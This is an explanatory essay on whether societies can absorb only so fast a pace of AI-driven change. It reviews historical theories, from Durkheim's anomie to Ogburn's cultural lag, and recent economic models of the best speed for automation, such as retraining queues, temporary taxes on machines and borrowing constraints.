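# Is There a Maximum Pace of AI-Driven Social Change That Societies Can Absorb?

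## What it would mean for social change to be too fast

A town can lose its main industry over forty years or over two, and a new machine can take a century or a decade to spread. Since the nineteenth century, sociologists, economists and historians have argued about whether the speed of such changes does harm by itself, apart from what changes and who loses by it. Deaths, addiction and political disorder rose after some rapid transitions but not after others that were just as rapid. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because its developers release stronger systems every few months. Some people now propose slowing this pace so that workplaces, courts, schools and families can keep up.

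That proposal is based on the idea that a society can absorb only so much change in a year. People who hold this idea may mean any of three things, and what a government should do depends on which of them is true.

### Three meanings of a maximum pace

If a region is going to lose 100,000 jobs, and about 10,000 of its workers retire or move away each year regardless, employers can cut 10,000 jobs a year without dismissing anyone. If they cut 20,000 a year, 10,000 workers a year are displaced, meaning they lose their jobs because an employer cuts, moves or automates the work, not because of their own conduct. This is roughly what people mean by a threshold, a pace beyond which harm jumps. If societies in general had a fixed threshold, harm would stay nearly flat as the pace of change increased, then rise sharply at about the same pace in different countries and decades.

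Harm may instead rise steadily with pace, with no threshold below which change is safe or above which harm jumps. Suppose a change of total size S proceeds at pace v, so that it lasts S/v years, and suppose the harm done in each year is k·v^a, where k and a are constants. Total harm is then k·S·v^(a−1). When a equals 1, total harm does not depend on pace, because going half as fast halves the harm each year but doubles the number of years. Slowing down reduces total harm only when a is greater than 1, for instance because 20,000 people looking for work at once compete for the same few vacancies. Evidence that faster change does more harm per year therefore does not show that slower change would do less harm overall. Economists have built formal models of the best speed for a transition around this kind of trade-off.

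The limit may also change over time. If the region's government pays for early retirement and the number of workers who leave voluntarily rises to 15,000 a year, the pace that employers can manage without dismissals rises by half. The general term is absorptive capacity, meaning how much change per year a society's institutions, labour markets and families can handle before harms rise steeply. On this view, the same pace should hurt some places and spare others, and the difference should correlate with something measurable, such as unemployment pay, household savings or the number of other employers nearby. But any result can be made to fit the idea if capacity is inferred afterwards from how well a country coped, so a fair test needs a measure of capacity taken before the change arrives.

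### Pace and what comes with it

Pace is how much changes per unit of time. Its effects are hard to isolate because fast changes also tend to be large, harmful, unexpected and forced. *The Roots of Addiction in Free Market Society* (Bruce Alexander, 2001) describes the clearances of the Scottish Highlands, which had nearly all of these features. From the later eighteenth century, landlords replaced tenant farmers with sheep. Families usually got a few months' notice, and when they refused to go, the sheriff burnt down their homes. They lost their land and often their country, and many lost the clan society in which they had a recognised place. The change was quick, but it was also very large, it made nearly everyone affected worse off, and the tenants had no say in it. We can't tell from the clearances alone how much of the misery a slower eviction would have prevented.

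A clean test of the effect of speed would compare two places that lost the same amount, with the same warning and help, but at different speeds. Such pairs are rare in history. Most studies measure the size or direction of a change, but people cite them as evidence about its speed.

AI complicates this further because it involves at least three speeds. Capability pace is how fast the best AI systems improve. Deployment pace is how fast organisations and individuals put AI to use. The pace of social change is how much work, law, habit and family life alter per year as a result. A laboratory can double a system's abilities in a few months while a hospital is still negotiating its first contract. If capabilities stopped improving tomorrow, firms could still go on reorganising around existing systems for years. Workers affected by deployment also face adjustment friction, which is anything that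 makes moving to new work slow or costly, such as retraining time, lack of savings or distance.

### How researchers measure the damage

Much of the evidence on rapid change comes from natural experiments, in which researchers use an event outside people's control to compare those more exposed to a change with those less exposed. If a distant head office shuts the factory in one of two similar towns, the other town shows roughly what would have happened without the closure. The comparison is less reliable the more the towns differ, and by itself it shows only the effect of losing a factory. To learn whether pace matters, researchers also need a third town where the factory declined slowly.

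The most objective measure of harm is excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected if earlier conditions or trends had continued. It can also be calculated for a single cause of death. Vienna had 48 suicides in the first four months of 1871, 44 in the same months of 1872 and 43 in 1873, an average of 45. In the first four months of 1874, at the height of a financial crisis, there were 73, or 28 more than expected. The excess depends on the baseline. Measured against 1873 alone it is 30, and if suicides had been rising for years beforehand, it would be smaller.

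### Sudden change, for better or worse

The Vienna figures come from *Suicide* (1897), where the French sociologist Émile Durkheim used them to open one of the earliest arguments that abrupt change can kill. Durkheim argued that suicides rise in sudden booms as well as in crashes, and that poverty therefore cannot explain the increase. In Prussia, wheat was cheaper in 1850 than in any other year between 1848 and 1881, and suicides rose by 13 per cent. After Italy's unification in 1870, steam power in industry multiplied and wages grew, while suicides rose from 29 per million people in the late 1860s to 40.6 in 1877. Suicides in France rose by 8 per cent in 1878, when Paris held a successful world exposition, and by 7 per cent in 1882, when the stock market crashed. Poor regions such as Ireland and Calabria had very few suicides.

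Durkheim argued that human wants have no natural limit, and that a shared sense of how much a person in a given position can reasonably expect keeps them bearable. An economic crash forces people to live below the level they are used to, while a boom removes the limit on what they expect, so no success satisfies them. In both cases the old standard fails before a new one exists, because, as Durkheim put it, "Time is required for the public conscience to reclassify men and things." He called this lack of regulation anomie. His theory predicts that suicide should rise after abrupt prosperity as it does after abrupt ruin, and that slow enrichment should do much less harm.

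Durkheim's evidence that crashes raise suicide is better than his evidence that booms do. The rise in Vienna matches the timing of the crash there to within months. The rise in Italy took place over many years in which cities also grew. He attributes a 90 per cent rise in Prussian suicides between 1875 and 1886 to victory and unification, but the financial crisis of 1873 had also struck Frankfurt, by then a Prussian city, where he counts 32 suicides in 1874 against a usual 22. Paris had 567 suicides in the seven months of the 1889 exposition, compared with 517 in the same months a year before. A gap that size would occur by chance about one time in eight.

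Durkheim also held that trade and industry are in a permanent state of anomie because they have lost the religious, political and guild rules that once restrained them. As evidence, he cited 440 suicides per million among French people in trade, compared with 240 in farming. This permanent anomie comes from missing rules and has little to do with the speed of change, so a society that rebuilt the rules could presumably withstand faster change. His theory is therefore closer to the idea of a moving limit than to a fixed one.

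Seventy years later, the American writer Alvin Toffler placed the limit in the body in *Future Shock* (1970). He had coined the phrase "future shock" in 1965 for the stress and disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time, and he held that the rate of change matters separately from its direction, and sometimes more. He argued that anything new sets off an orienting response, in which the pupils widen, the muscles tense and the heart changes rhythm. If the demand to adapt continues, the adrenal glands release hormones that mobilise the body's reserves. Pleasant events can do this too. In a Swedish experiment, office workers' output of stress hormones rose significantly during a comedy, as it did during a war film and a thriller. In his view, each response causes a little wear, and a person who must adapt too often eventually falls ill.

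His best evidence was a study of about 3,000 men on three US Navy cruisers. Before a six-month voyage, the researchers Ransom Arthur and Richard Rahe asked each man which changes he had been through in the past year, from a promotion or a new baby to a death or trouble with the law. They did not ask whether the change was welcome. After the voyage, they checked the ships' medical records. The 10% of men who had been through the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% who had been through the least.

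This shows that eventful years precede illness, but not that good events do harm, because the score adds good and bad events together, and divorces and bereavements could account for the whole difference. Comparing the two extremes can't reveal a threshold either, since harm that rose evenly across all ten groups could produce the same gap. Toffler also cites a British study of 4,486 widowers whose death rate was about 40 per cent above normal in the first six months of widowhood, and suggests that the many practical changes forced on a widower may explain this better than grief does. The figure is a good example of excess mortality, but it can't separate the two explanations, because widowers face grief and practical changes at once. Even if an eventful year does harm an individual, that doesn't show that faster technology gives the average person more eventful years.

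Toffler's readers disagree about how close the limit is. In *Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015), a professional futurist judged people to be more adaptive and resilient than Toffler had forecast, but granted that one could make a compelling case either way. According to a retrospective in the online magazine Resilience, almost nobody remembers the remedies in the last part of the book, though everyone remembers the shock. Those remedies included crisis counselling, new kinds of schooling and an ombudsman for technology, and they make sense only if institutions can widen the range of change that people tolerate.

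### Institutions that fall behind

Toffler credited an earlier sociologist, William Ogburn, with showing how stress arises when parts of a society change at different rates. Ogburn hypothesized in 1922 that material culture (machines, factories, buildings) usually changes first, and that the laws, customs and family arrangements adapted to it change later. He called this delay, during which harm accumulates, cultural lag.

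Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. Under the common law, an injured American worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and the employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow employee's fault. These rules worked tolerably well for small workshops with simple tools, but Ogburn judged that railways, mines and factories had made them inadequate some time between 1850 and 1870. General state laws providing automatic compensation came into force only from about 1911. Ogburn considered the law to have caught up by 1915, after a lag of about half a century. Applying later accident rates to earlier employment figures, he estimated that accidents killed roughly 300,000 male industrial workers between 1870 and 1910. In New York, even after a reform of the liability law, insurers paid out on about one in eight reported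 injuries.

If Ogburn is right, harm should be worse during the lag than before or after it. Lags should also accumulate if invention keeps accelerating while institutions do not, possibly until people overthrow the old arrangements in a revolution. Ogburn had some support for the first prediction. In a group of iron and steel plants, accidents became about half as frequent in the five years after 1912, as compensation laws spread, though he acknowledged that the laws were not the only cause.

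The start of a lag is hard to date because it depends on an opinion about when a law should have passed, not just the record of when it did. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes the concept's long life to this mixture of fact and opinion, which let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Heather Osborne goes further and finds the hypothesis scientifically and theoretically unsound, with faults including selective cases, weak causal explanation and an assumption that the parts of a culture ought to fit together.

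Ogburn's own dates are useful even if these criticisms are right. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, well before the American states, although all of them had much the same machines. So the technology did not determine how long the delay lasted. A society's speed of response also seems to change over time, though the evidence here comes from only two poisons. Match factories used white phosphorus, which rotted workers' jaws, from the 1830s, and most governments took until about 1912 to ban it. Radium paint, which did similar damage from about 1914, had gone out of use by around 1970 at the latest.

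In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi explicitly compares the speed of change with the speed of adjustment. He discusses the enclosures of Tudor England, when landowners turned ploughland into sheep pasture and drove out the people who had farmed it. The Crown legislated against enclosure for generations and failed to stop it. Polanyi thought the purpose of the laws was to slow enclosure, and that historians who judged them futile had missed this. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction", he wrote, and governments can often influence the rate even when they cannot control the direction. Whether enclosure ruined the dispossessed depended on how fast it drove them off the land compared with how fast they could find other work, some of it in the woollen industry that the new pastures supplied.

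Polanyi's argument is the clearest statement of the case for slowing a change that one cannot or does not wish to prevent. It implies that, for the same amount of pasture, counties where royal officials held enclosure back should have had fewer deserted villages and vagrants. Historians could check this, but Polanyi does not propose the test. He asserts that without the Crown's policy the pace "might have been ruinous", but he also mentions that the Crown relieved the victims, so his account again does not separate the effect of slower change from the effect of protection.

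Polanyi's account of the Industrial Revolution is hard to reconcile with his account of enclosure. He blames the disaster of industrialisation on a new kind of economy, which turned labour and land into goods for sale, and remarks that the gradual arrival of these conditions made the transformation no less startling. In that passage, the kind of change matters much more than its pace. His idea of a "double movement" links the two accounts. As markets expanded, a countermovement grew up to protect society from them. One can read this countermovement as society building its capacity to absorb change, usually late. In the 1960s the political scientist Samuel Huntington and the economist Mancur Olson asked whether rapid change also destabilises governments.

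### Lost ties and addiction

Alexander builds on Polanyi. He defines dislocation as the lack of what the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson called psychosocial integration, a state in which people flourish both as individuals and as members of a community. Alexander argues that market societies produce widespread dislocation because markets for labour and land work best when people move to where the jobs are and set aside obligations to kin, village or church. Those who cannot rebuild their ties find substitutes, such as a gang, a drug, gambling or work, and he defines addiction as clinging to a substitute when nothing better is available. He considers dislocation necessary for addiction but not sufficient, since some dislocated people become depressed or violent instead, and some recover.

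The theory predicts that addiction will follow the destruction of social ties even where people are fed and housed, and that a drug alone will not addict people whose ties are intact. Alexander says the ideal test would be a historical case of extreme dislocation without other possible causes of addiction, such as poverty, disease or a new drug, and he offers two cases that come close.

The first concerns Canada's indigenous peoples. He reports that he found no anthropologist who mentioned anything resembling addiction among them before European contact. After contact, many groups abstained from alcohol or drank moderately for long periods. Alcoholism became widespread when governments set out to assimilate them, taking their land and sending their children, often by force, to residential schools that taught them to despise their own language. This order of events supports his account over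 the popular belief that indigenous people have an inborn weakness for alcohol. But assimilation was a deliberate assault that included abuse, so the case is of little use in judging what a similar cultural change would have done had people chosen it.

The other case is closer to a natural experiment. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in northern Canada, recruited young men from the Orkney Islands off Scotland because they were sober, obedient and used to the cold. They went willingly and were adequately fed, but only one ship a year connected them to home, and drinking at the trading posts became notorious. The evidence consists of sermons and reports of smuggling and drunken accidents, with no rates to compare, and the posts were all-male places with a steady supply of brandy. If the case holds, it counts against treating coercion as essential. It also has nothing to do with the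 pace of social change, because the men had lost companionship while the posts themselves changed very little.

Alexander considers an objection to his own theory, the reports from the 1980s that crack cocaine addicted everyone who tried it. Later surveys found that only a small fraction of users became addicted, and that they came mostly from visibly dislocated groups. This is a good reply to the claim that the drug alone causes addiction. In *Does Capitalism Cause Addiction?*, Lucy Bryant asks why addiction varies between societies when drug use is broadly similar. Alexander's answer is dislocation, which is hard to refute as long as the term can cover executives, immigrants, neglected children and Soviet farmers alike. Anyone testing it has to measure people's ties before the addiction begins. The theory bears on the pace of change only if fast change breaks ties sooner than people can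 form new ones, which is a plausible but separate assumption.

### The argument that AI exceeds an adaptive limit

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo applied these ideas to AI. Nardo argued that the economy has an adaptive limit, a maximum rate at which it can adapt to new technology. Exceeding that limit, in Nardo's view, generally brings no social or economic benefit and creates serious risks and costs. Nardo claimed that AI was already advancing faster than the limit and concluded that developers should slow down.

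Nardo derives the limit from how slowly economies adjust. Prices are sticky, employees have contracts, a degree takes three to six years, and an unfit company can survive for five to ten. Nardo guesses from such figures that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of the first version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reached the public about three months after ChatGPT. Nardo argues that the benefits would have been the same if OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until some time between 2028 and 2033. Nardo proposes capping growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is about 58 per cent, or a doubling every 18 months.

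This is not enough to establish that a limit exists, because an economy that takes seven years to settle after a new tool may be able to absorb others in the meantime. One reader replied that the effects of GPT-4 would unfold over the same years as those of GPT-3.5, and another that a firm starting late would go straight to the newest model, much as developing countries skipped landline telephones. Nardo answered that GPT-3.5 might shift 10 per cent of labour between jobs and GPT-4 a further 4 per cent, and that spreading the movement out would be safer. These figures are guesses, but if they are right, GPT-4 adds less than half as much adjustment as GPT-3.5, so the two would not each need a full adjustment period.

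The claim that extra speed brings no benefit also drew objections. One reader predicted that a much better model would change how programmers and writers work within a month. Another replied that this was true of enthusiasts, but that even a model without GPT-4's flaws would take years to make a difference the average American could notice. They disagree about deployment pace, which data on use and output can settle. The same data would help show whether AI has passed the limit. Nardo compares the time between two product releases, a measure of capability pace, with the time workers and governments need to adjust, but the comparison needs evidence about what happens between a release and that adjustment.

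The step about harms lumps together unemployment, fraud and human extinction. Only some of these depend on how fast a society can adapt, and a machine that could kill everyone would be dangerous even if it arrived slowly. The proposed cap also does not follow from the estimate of five to ten years, because growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would still multiply training compute by 10 over five years and by 100 over ten.

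Several readers doubted that pace was the real problem. One wrote that workers leaving farms went into factories and workers leaving factories went into services, but workers leaving services have nowhere obvious to go. Nardo answered that elections take five to ten years to correct errors, so a slow enough change leaves voters time to redistribute wealth if they want to. Another reader objected that democracy might not last long once most people had become economically and militarily irrelevant. Slowing down would also have been difficult in practice, because if OpenAI had withheld GPT-4, other countries would still have had similar technology long before 2033.

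## Economic models of the best speed for a transition

Nardo assumed that yearly harm rises more than proportionally with pace; otherwise, slowing down would not reduce total harm. Since 2022, several economists have built models that explain this relationship, each through a particular adjustment friction, such as a crowded retraining system or workers who cannot borrow. The economists disagree about what should slow down, and two of them find that slower technological progress would have left people worse off. All of them assume the technology is safe and study only the costs of adjusting to it, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how to regulate a technology while people are still learning about it.

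### A queue for retraining

*Too Fast to Adjust*, by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026), comes closest to isolating the effect of speed. It holds constant how much work machines eventually take over and varies only how quickly that happens. This comparison is rarely possible with historical cases.

His model starts with adoption. Some share of jobs, written ī, will eventually go to machines, and a is the fraction of that share already gone. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at the start and the end and fastest in the middle:

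da/dt = κ·a·(1 − a)

The constant κ (kappa) sets the speed of adoption. Displacement in any year is ī·κ·a·(1 − a), which peaks at īκ/4 of all workers per year when a is one half. Doubling κ doubles the peak, but the total share of workers displaced stays at ī.

Displaced workers join a queue, U, of people who are unemployed and retraining. They leave it in one of two ways. They find work that machines cannot do, at a rate ρ (rho) per year, or they give up and leave the labour force for good, at a rate µ (mu). If Φ (phi) is the number of newly displaced workers per year, the queue changes at the rate

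dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + µ)·U

Levy Yeyati calls ρ "retraining capacity." It depends on public spending on training and job placement, on employment law and education, and on how easily people can move.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ī is 20% of workers, ρ is 0.3 a year and, for now, nobody gives up. On the S-curve, the ratio of automated work to work still awaiting automation grows at the rate κ. Adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in about 4.4/κ years, the time this ratio takes to grow 81-fold.

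| Illustrative example | Slow adoption (κ = 0.2) | Fast adoption (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of final adoption | 22 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement | 1% of workers a year | 5% of workers a year |
| Longest queue | 3.1% of workers | 9.5% of workers |
| Average time in the queue | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

When adoption is five times as fast, the queue of displaced workers is about three times as long at its peak. But displaced workers wait an average of 3.3 years for work in both cases, because a longer queue does not lower anyone's chance of finding work in a given year. So as long as nobody gives up looking, speed affects when people are unemployed and how many are unemployed at once, but not the total amount of unemployment.

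In this model, speed therefore does lasting damage only by making more displaced workers give up. If they gave up at a constant rate, the same proportion would be lost at any speed. Levy Yeyati instead makes this rate, µ, rise when newly displaced workers arrive faster than the system places people in jobs. Early in the example, arrivals run at about 1.7 times placements under slow adoption and 4.3 times under fast adoption. Workers who see this conclude that their prospects are poor, and more of them stop trying. Retrained workers also crowd into the remaining jobs, which lowers pay there and makes retraining less worthwhile for everyone still in the queue.

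Levy Yeyati derives four results:

- Peak unemployment rises with the speed of adoption and with the share of jobs automated, and falls with retraining capacity.
- Faster adoption drives more people out of the labour force permanently.
- Wages in the remaining jobs are lower at first under fast adoption and higher later, because fewer people are left to compete for those jobs.
- Welfare is highest at some intermediate speed. Competing firms go faster than this because none of them counts the crowding it causes in the retraining system, the workers who never return, or the lower pay of people already in the remaining jobs.

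He illustrates the second and third results with 35% of jobs automated and a ρ of 0.2. Labour force participation settles at 93.2% of its original level when κ is 0.15 and at 85.3% when κ is 1. Wages are lower in the fast economy for about 33 years, but they end at 84.6% of their starting level, compared with 79.6% in the slow one. After that point, wages alone would make fast adoption look better for workers.

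The best speed, κ, also depends on retraining. When ρ is higher, the economy can absorb faster displacement without losing people, so the best κ is higher too. Levy Yeyati concludes that governments should invest in retraining and then let adoption accelerate, and that capacity built before displacement peaks does far more good than capacity built in response to it. In this model, the limit of absorptive capacity moves with ρ, which researchers could in principle measure in advance from job-finding rates.

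### What the best speed depends on

With his chosen numbers, Levy Yeyati finds that the best κ is 0.36, or about 12 years from 10% to 90% of final adoption. He compares this with a market speed of 0.90, or about five years, which is an illustration, not an estimate. He takes a range of 0.3 to 0.6 from surveys of AI adoption, so by his figures AI adoption could be anywhere from slightly slower than the best speed to about 1.7 times as fast.

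The result also depends on a fixed endpoint. Because ī never changes, faster adoption only brings the same gains forward, which limits its value. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that the real endpoint will move with prices, regulation and AI's capabilities. If faster adoption also led people to invent new kinds of work sooner, speed would be more valuable. He shows part of this effect in an extension where new tasks appear at their own rate, and the best speed of adoption rises with that rate. The model also leaves out the extra demand for workers from rising output, and he says this omission overstates both the number who give up and the case for slowing down.

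The low optimum depends heavily on how Levy Yeyati values permanent exit from work. Over a century, total labour income differs by only 0.7% between his slow and fast economies, and the fast one is ahead until about year 76. The two differ much more in how many people have stopped working. In calculating the best speed, he counts each year of permanent exit five times as much as a year of unemployment, on top of the lost output, to reflect harms such as worse health and lost skills. That weight may be reasonable, but nobody has measured it. He plans to calibrate it by matching the gap between the market speed and the best speed, which is what the model is supposed to find.

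His general proof that an intermediate best speed always exists also has a gap. One step requires the cost of unemployment, with later years counted for less, to keep rising by at least a fixed amount with every further increase in speed. But that cost has a ceiling, because no more than ī of all workers can be unemployed at once. He has therefore shown the best speed of 0.36 only for one set of numbers. With a small enough penalty on exit, the fastest possible adoption would be best.

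Even with these numbers, the model has no threshold. Permanent exit rises from 3% of the working-age population when κ is 0.05 to 15% when κ is 1.2, but most of the rise comes at low speeds and the curve is nearly flat at high ones. Slowing a moderate transition could therefore keep many more people in work than slightly slowing a very fast one.

The shape of the curve depends on whether capacity grows with the number of people waiting. In Levy Yeyati's equations, the number of people placed each year is ρ·U, so doubling the queue doubles placements. If there were instead a fixed number of training places, enough for 2% of workers a year, and ī were 20%, a queue would form only once κ passed 0.4. A fixed limit may better describe a region with a few full colleges, while capacity that grows with the queue may better describe a national labour market with many employers. A threshold is therefore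 possible, but it would come from a specific bottleneck, and adding training places would raise it.

### Taxing machines and slowing invention

In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), Nils Lehr of the International Monetary Fund and Pascual Restrepo of Yale find that governments should tax new labour-replacing technology for a time and then phase the tax out, but that slower technological progress would have brought no benefit in the cases they study.

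In one economic model, a machine learns to do certain jobs and gets cheaper every year. Wages in those jobs fall with the machine's cost, because an employer will not pay a person more than the machine costs. Workers can move to other jobs, where wages are rising, but each has only a small chance of doing so each year. Everyone gains in the long run, but workers still in the affected jobs suffer while their wages fall.

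Lehr and Restrepo use studies of workers' pay to infer how quickly workers leave disrupted jobs. Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth over the next 22 years than comparable workers. The model reproduces this when only 2.7% of workers leave disrupted jobs each year. For industries hit by Chinese imports, the rate is 1.8%. At these rates, ignoring retirement, half of the workers would still be in the affected jobs after 26 and 39 years, respectively. In the model, automating routine jobs without a tax leaves the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lives.

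The best policy in both cases is a temporary tax of roughly 5% to 10%. For automation, the tax starts at 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995 and, in the least gradual version, falls to 1% by 2020. It turns the affected workers' loss into a gain of up to 1%. If workers can save, the best policy holds the technology back entirely for about five years. Like an advance announcement by the government, this delay gives people time to build up savings and start to move, so part of the benefit of going slowly comes from the warning.

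Slower invention has the same effect on wages as the tax, but it uses up more resources. Suppose firms spend $1,000 on machines, and either the government adds a 5% tax or the machines are 5% more expensive to make. In both cases using a machine costs 5% more, and the wages of workers who compete with it rise by the same amount. But the tax raises $50 that the government can give back to households, whereas the more expensive machines use up an extra $50 worth of real resources. The tax does cause some waste, because firms forgo a few machines that would have been slightly cheaper than workers, but this loss is tiny when the tax is small.

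When Lehr and Restrepo halved the speed at which the technology improved, keeping its final level the same and imposing no tax, welfare fell by 0.42% for automation and 0.05% for Chinese imports. This result depends on the model's parameter values. Faster progress is most likely to be good when workers move quickly, when affected households do not have to cut their spending much, and when the technology improves slowly at first. A technology that arrives abruptly and strands people for decades could fail all three conditions. But with the best taxes in place, faster progress is always better in their model, because the government can use the tax to reproduce any slower path it prefers.

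Lehr and Restrepo's distinction corresponds to the one between deployment pace and capability pace. Their reasoning supports a tax on use, which slows deployment, but not Nardo's cap on training compute, which would slow capability. However, they assume that nothing in the economy affects how fast the technology improves. If AI developers pay for new models out of sales, or improve them by watching how customers use them, a tax on use would also slow capability and lose some of its advantage.

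In these models, the government would have no reason to tax machines if it could pay exactly the people who lost out. In practice, governments struggle to identify them. For each dollar of labour income that Americans lost to trade, payments from the programme set up to help them rose by less than one cent. A tax on the technology helps affected workers without the government having to identify them, because it raises wages only in the jobs where machines compete with people.

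### Colombia's tariff cut

Lehr and Restrepo also apply the model to Colombia's trade reform, where the government chose the speed. In 1990 Colombia's average tariff on manufactured imports was 40%, and surcharges and other barriers raised the effective rate to as much as 75%. The new government of César Gaviria planned to open the economy gradually. It then worried that firms would not believe in a slow reform and that opponents would have time to stop it, so it made nearly all the changes in two years. By 1992 most manufacturing industries had an effective rate of about 25%. Imports rose from 10% of national output in 1989 to 15% in 1993.

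The model implies that this was too fast. On the best path, a large immediate cut leaves tariffs 6% to 14% above their permanent level, and further cuts reduce the excess to between 1% and 5% by 2020. A cut as quick as the real one would have been right only if about 20% of workers a year could leave the affected industries. Lehr and Restrepo put the actual rate at 3%.

The reform hurt the affected workers mainly through its size and direction, so a better speed would not have helped them very much. These workers made up 3.4% of the workforce and became 10% to 12% worse off, while everyone else became 2.4% better off. The best gradual path would have reduced the affected workers' loss by only one or two percentage points, so at least four-fifths of the harm would still have happened.

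The estimate for Colombia is also less certain than the American ones. Lehr and Restrepo had no data on what happened to individual workers, so they inferred the 3% from how much wages fell in industries that lost protection. The model also leaves out politics. If Gaviria's ministers were right that a slow reform would have collapsed, they had to choose between a fast reform and none.

### Workers who cannot borrow

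Lehr and Restrepo justify their tax by how it helps people who lose out from automation. In *Inefficient Automation* (2022), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue that automation can be too fast even for a government that does not care about inequality. They start from the facts that displaced workers take time to find new work and that banks will not lend to them while they look.

When displaced workers cannot borrow against future wages, firms that decide on their shareholders' terms alone automate sooner than makes sense for the economy as a whole. The gains from automation build up slowly, as workers move to where they are more useful. Shareholders can wait for those gains, but a worker who has lost a job and expects a decent one only in three years needs money much more now than later. Suppose a project lowers the country's income by $100 this year and raises it by $110 next year. Shareholders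 who can borrow at 5% will approve it, while a displaced worker who is cutting back on food might refuse even $130 next year in exchange for $100 now.

The remedy is to slow automation while displaced workers are moving to other work, and not to intervene afterwards. In a version of the model fitted to American data, the best speed is at most half of what firms would choose, and slowing to it is worth about as much as a 4% rise in everyone's consumption. If the government also cares about inequality, the gain is about 6%. The best speed is lower still when displaced workers stay unemployed for longer than the three months assumed in the main version. Giving each displaced worker $10,000 helps less than slowing automation, because the money does little for people whose incomes stay low for years.

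These figures come from the 2022 draft. In the version published in 2025, Beraja and Zorzi keep the central argument that automation lowers workers' incomes early in the transition, when they are least able to borrow. This problem would disappear if displaced workers could borrow freely or the government could fully make up for their lack of credit. The model therefore predicts that equally fast automation should do less damage where households have savings.

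In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the slowest workers take decades to move, while in Beraja and Zorzi's they spend only months out of work. Both pairs of authors still favour slowing deployment with a temporary tax. They differ on slower invention mainly because it is not examined by Beraja and Zorzi, whose model has firms decide how much to automate with existing technology.

### Skills that older workers do not have

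If workers can hardly move between occupations, slowing a transition by a few years may make little difference. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) examines what determines how quickly workers move by comparing two American transitions. It uses census records of men aged 16 to 64 to follow the occupations that gained most from new manufacturing methods after 1900 and from computers and communications technology after 1980.

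After 1900, employment in manufacturing occupations grew quickly, and older and younger men joined them to a similar extent. After 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose fast, but their share of employment hardly changed for 20 years. When it did grow, the whole increase came from younger workers. Adão and colleagues explain the difference by skill specificity, meaning how far the skills a new technology requires differ from those people in other jobs already have. Much of the workforce in 1900 was already doing tasks fairly similar to factory work, whereas few people outside computer-intensive occupations in 1980 were doing work similar to those jobs.

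They then built a model with overlapping generations, in which young people choose their skills when they start work and older people mostly keep the ones they have. The model reproduced both transitions when they changed only how easily older workers can switch skills. If older workers cannot switch, the economy adjusts only as new generations start work, and the welfare lost to slow adjustment is much larger than if they can. Making it moderately easy for them to switch removes about a third of that loss.

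The two episodes differ in many ways besides skills, including the First World War and the Depression in the earlier one. Adão and colleagues checked part of this by measuring how much electricity each manufacturing industry used. They also found that within each period, occupations with less familiar tasks grew less and had larger pay rises, so their explanation doesn't rest only on comparing the two episodes.

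In the other models, a transition is slow because firms adopt the technology gradually, which gives workers time to adjust. The computer transition was slow because workers could not adapt to the technology, and this slowness was a disadvantage. So a long transition in the historical record was not necessarily easy on workers. This also means that a short delay does little if only new entrants can adapt. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that a new generation replaces about 2% of workers each year, so postponing a technology by two years would renew about 4% of the workforce. Renewing most of it would take decades.

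Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026) adds age to his model of a retraining queue. Older workers in the model retrain at 60% of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to give up. When 75% of displaced workers are young, the best κ is about 0.35, which means adoption takes 12 to 13 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. When only 35% are young, the best κ is about 0.24, and the same rise takes 18 years. The same speed of adoption can therefore be acceptable in a country with a young workforce and too fast in one with an older workforce. He also cites American evidence, however, that generative AI has so far replaced beginners more than experienced staff. He argues that young people may lose more jobs, but older people remain less likely to recover from losing one. If most of the displaced are young, the best κ in his main model would be nearer 0.35.

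### When firms lose their customers

In two models from March 2026, automation reduces demand because workers who lose their wages stop buying things. Firms that save money by automating then have fewer customers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might automate more jobs than is good for them as a group, even if they could all foresee the consequences. Let s be what a firm saves by automating one job, and let ℓ be the spending in that sector that the displaced worker gives up. If there are N equal firms, each loses only ℓ/N in sales when it automates a job, and its rivals lose the rest. Each further job also costs more to automate than the last, with the added cost equal to k times the share already automated. A firm acting alone therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, whereas firms acting together would stop at the smaller share (s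 − ℓ)/k.

Suppose AI does a job for 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the income they lose. A firm that automates the job then saves 70% of the wage (s), while the sector loses sales worth 35% of it (ℓ). With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Promises among firms to hold back would fail, since each gains by automating regardless of what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and giving workers shares in the firm reduce the problem without removing it, that a universal basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, and that only a tax on automation corrects it.

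This model is about whether firms automate too much, not whether they automate too fast. Each firm chooses once, and the model does not include time. Pace matters only through the share of lost income that new jobs replace, which would presumably be higher if layoffs came slowly enough for people to find work in between. The basic version also counts lost wages and profits as harm but leaves out the benefit to the remaining buyers, who pay less for the same goods because output stays the same when demand falls. It also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and still find too much automation, but the size of the effect depends on where the profits go.

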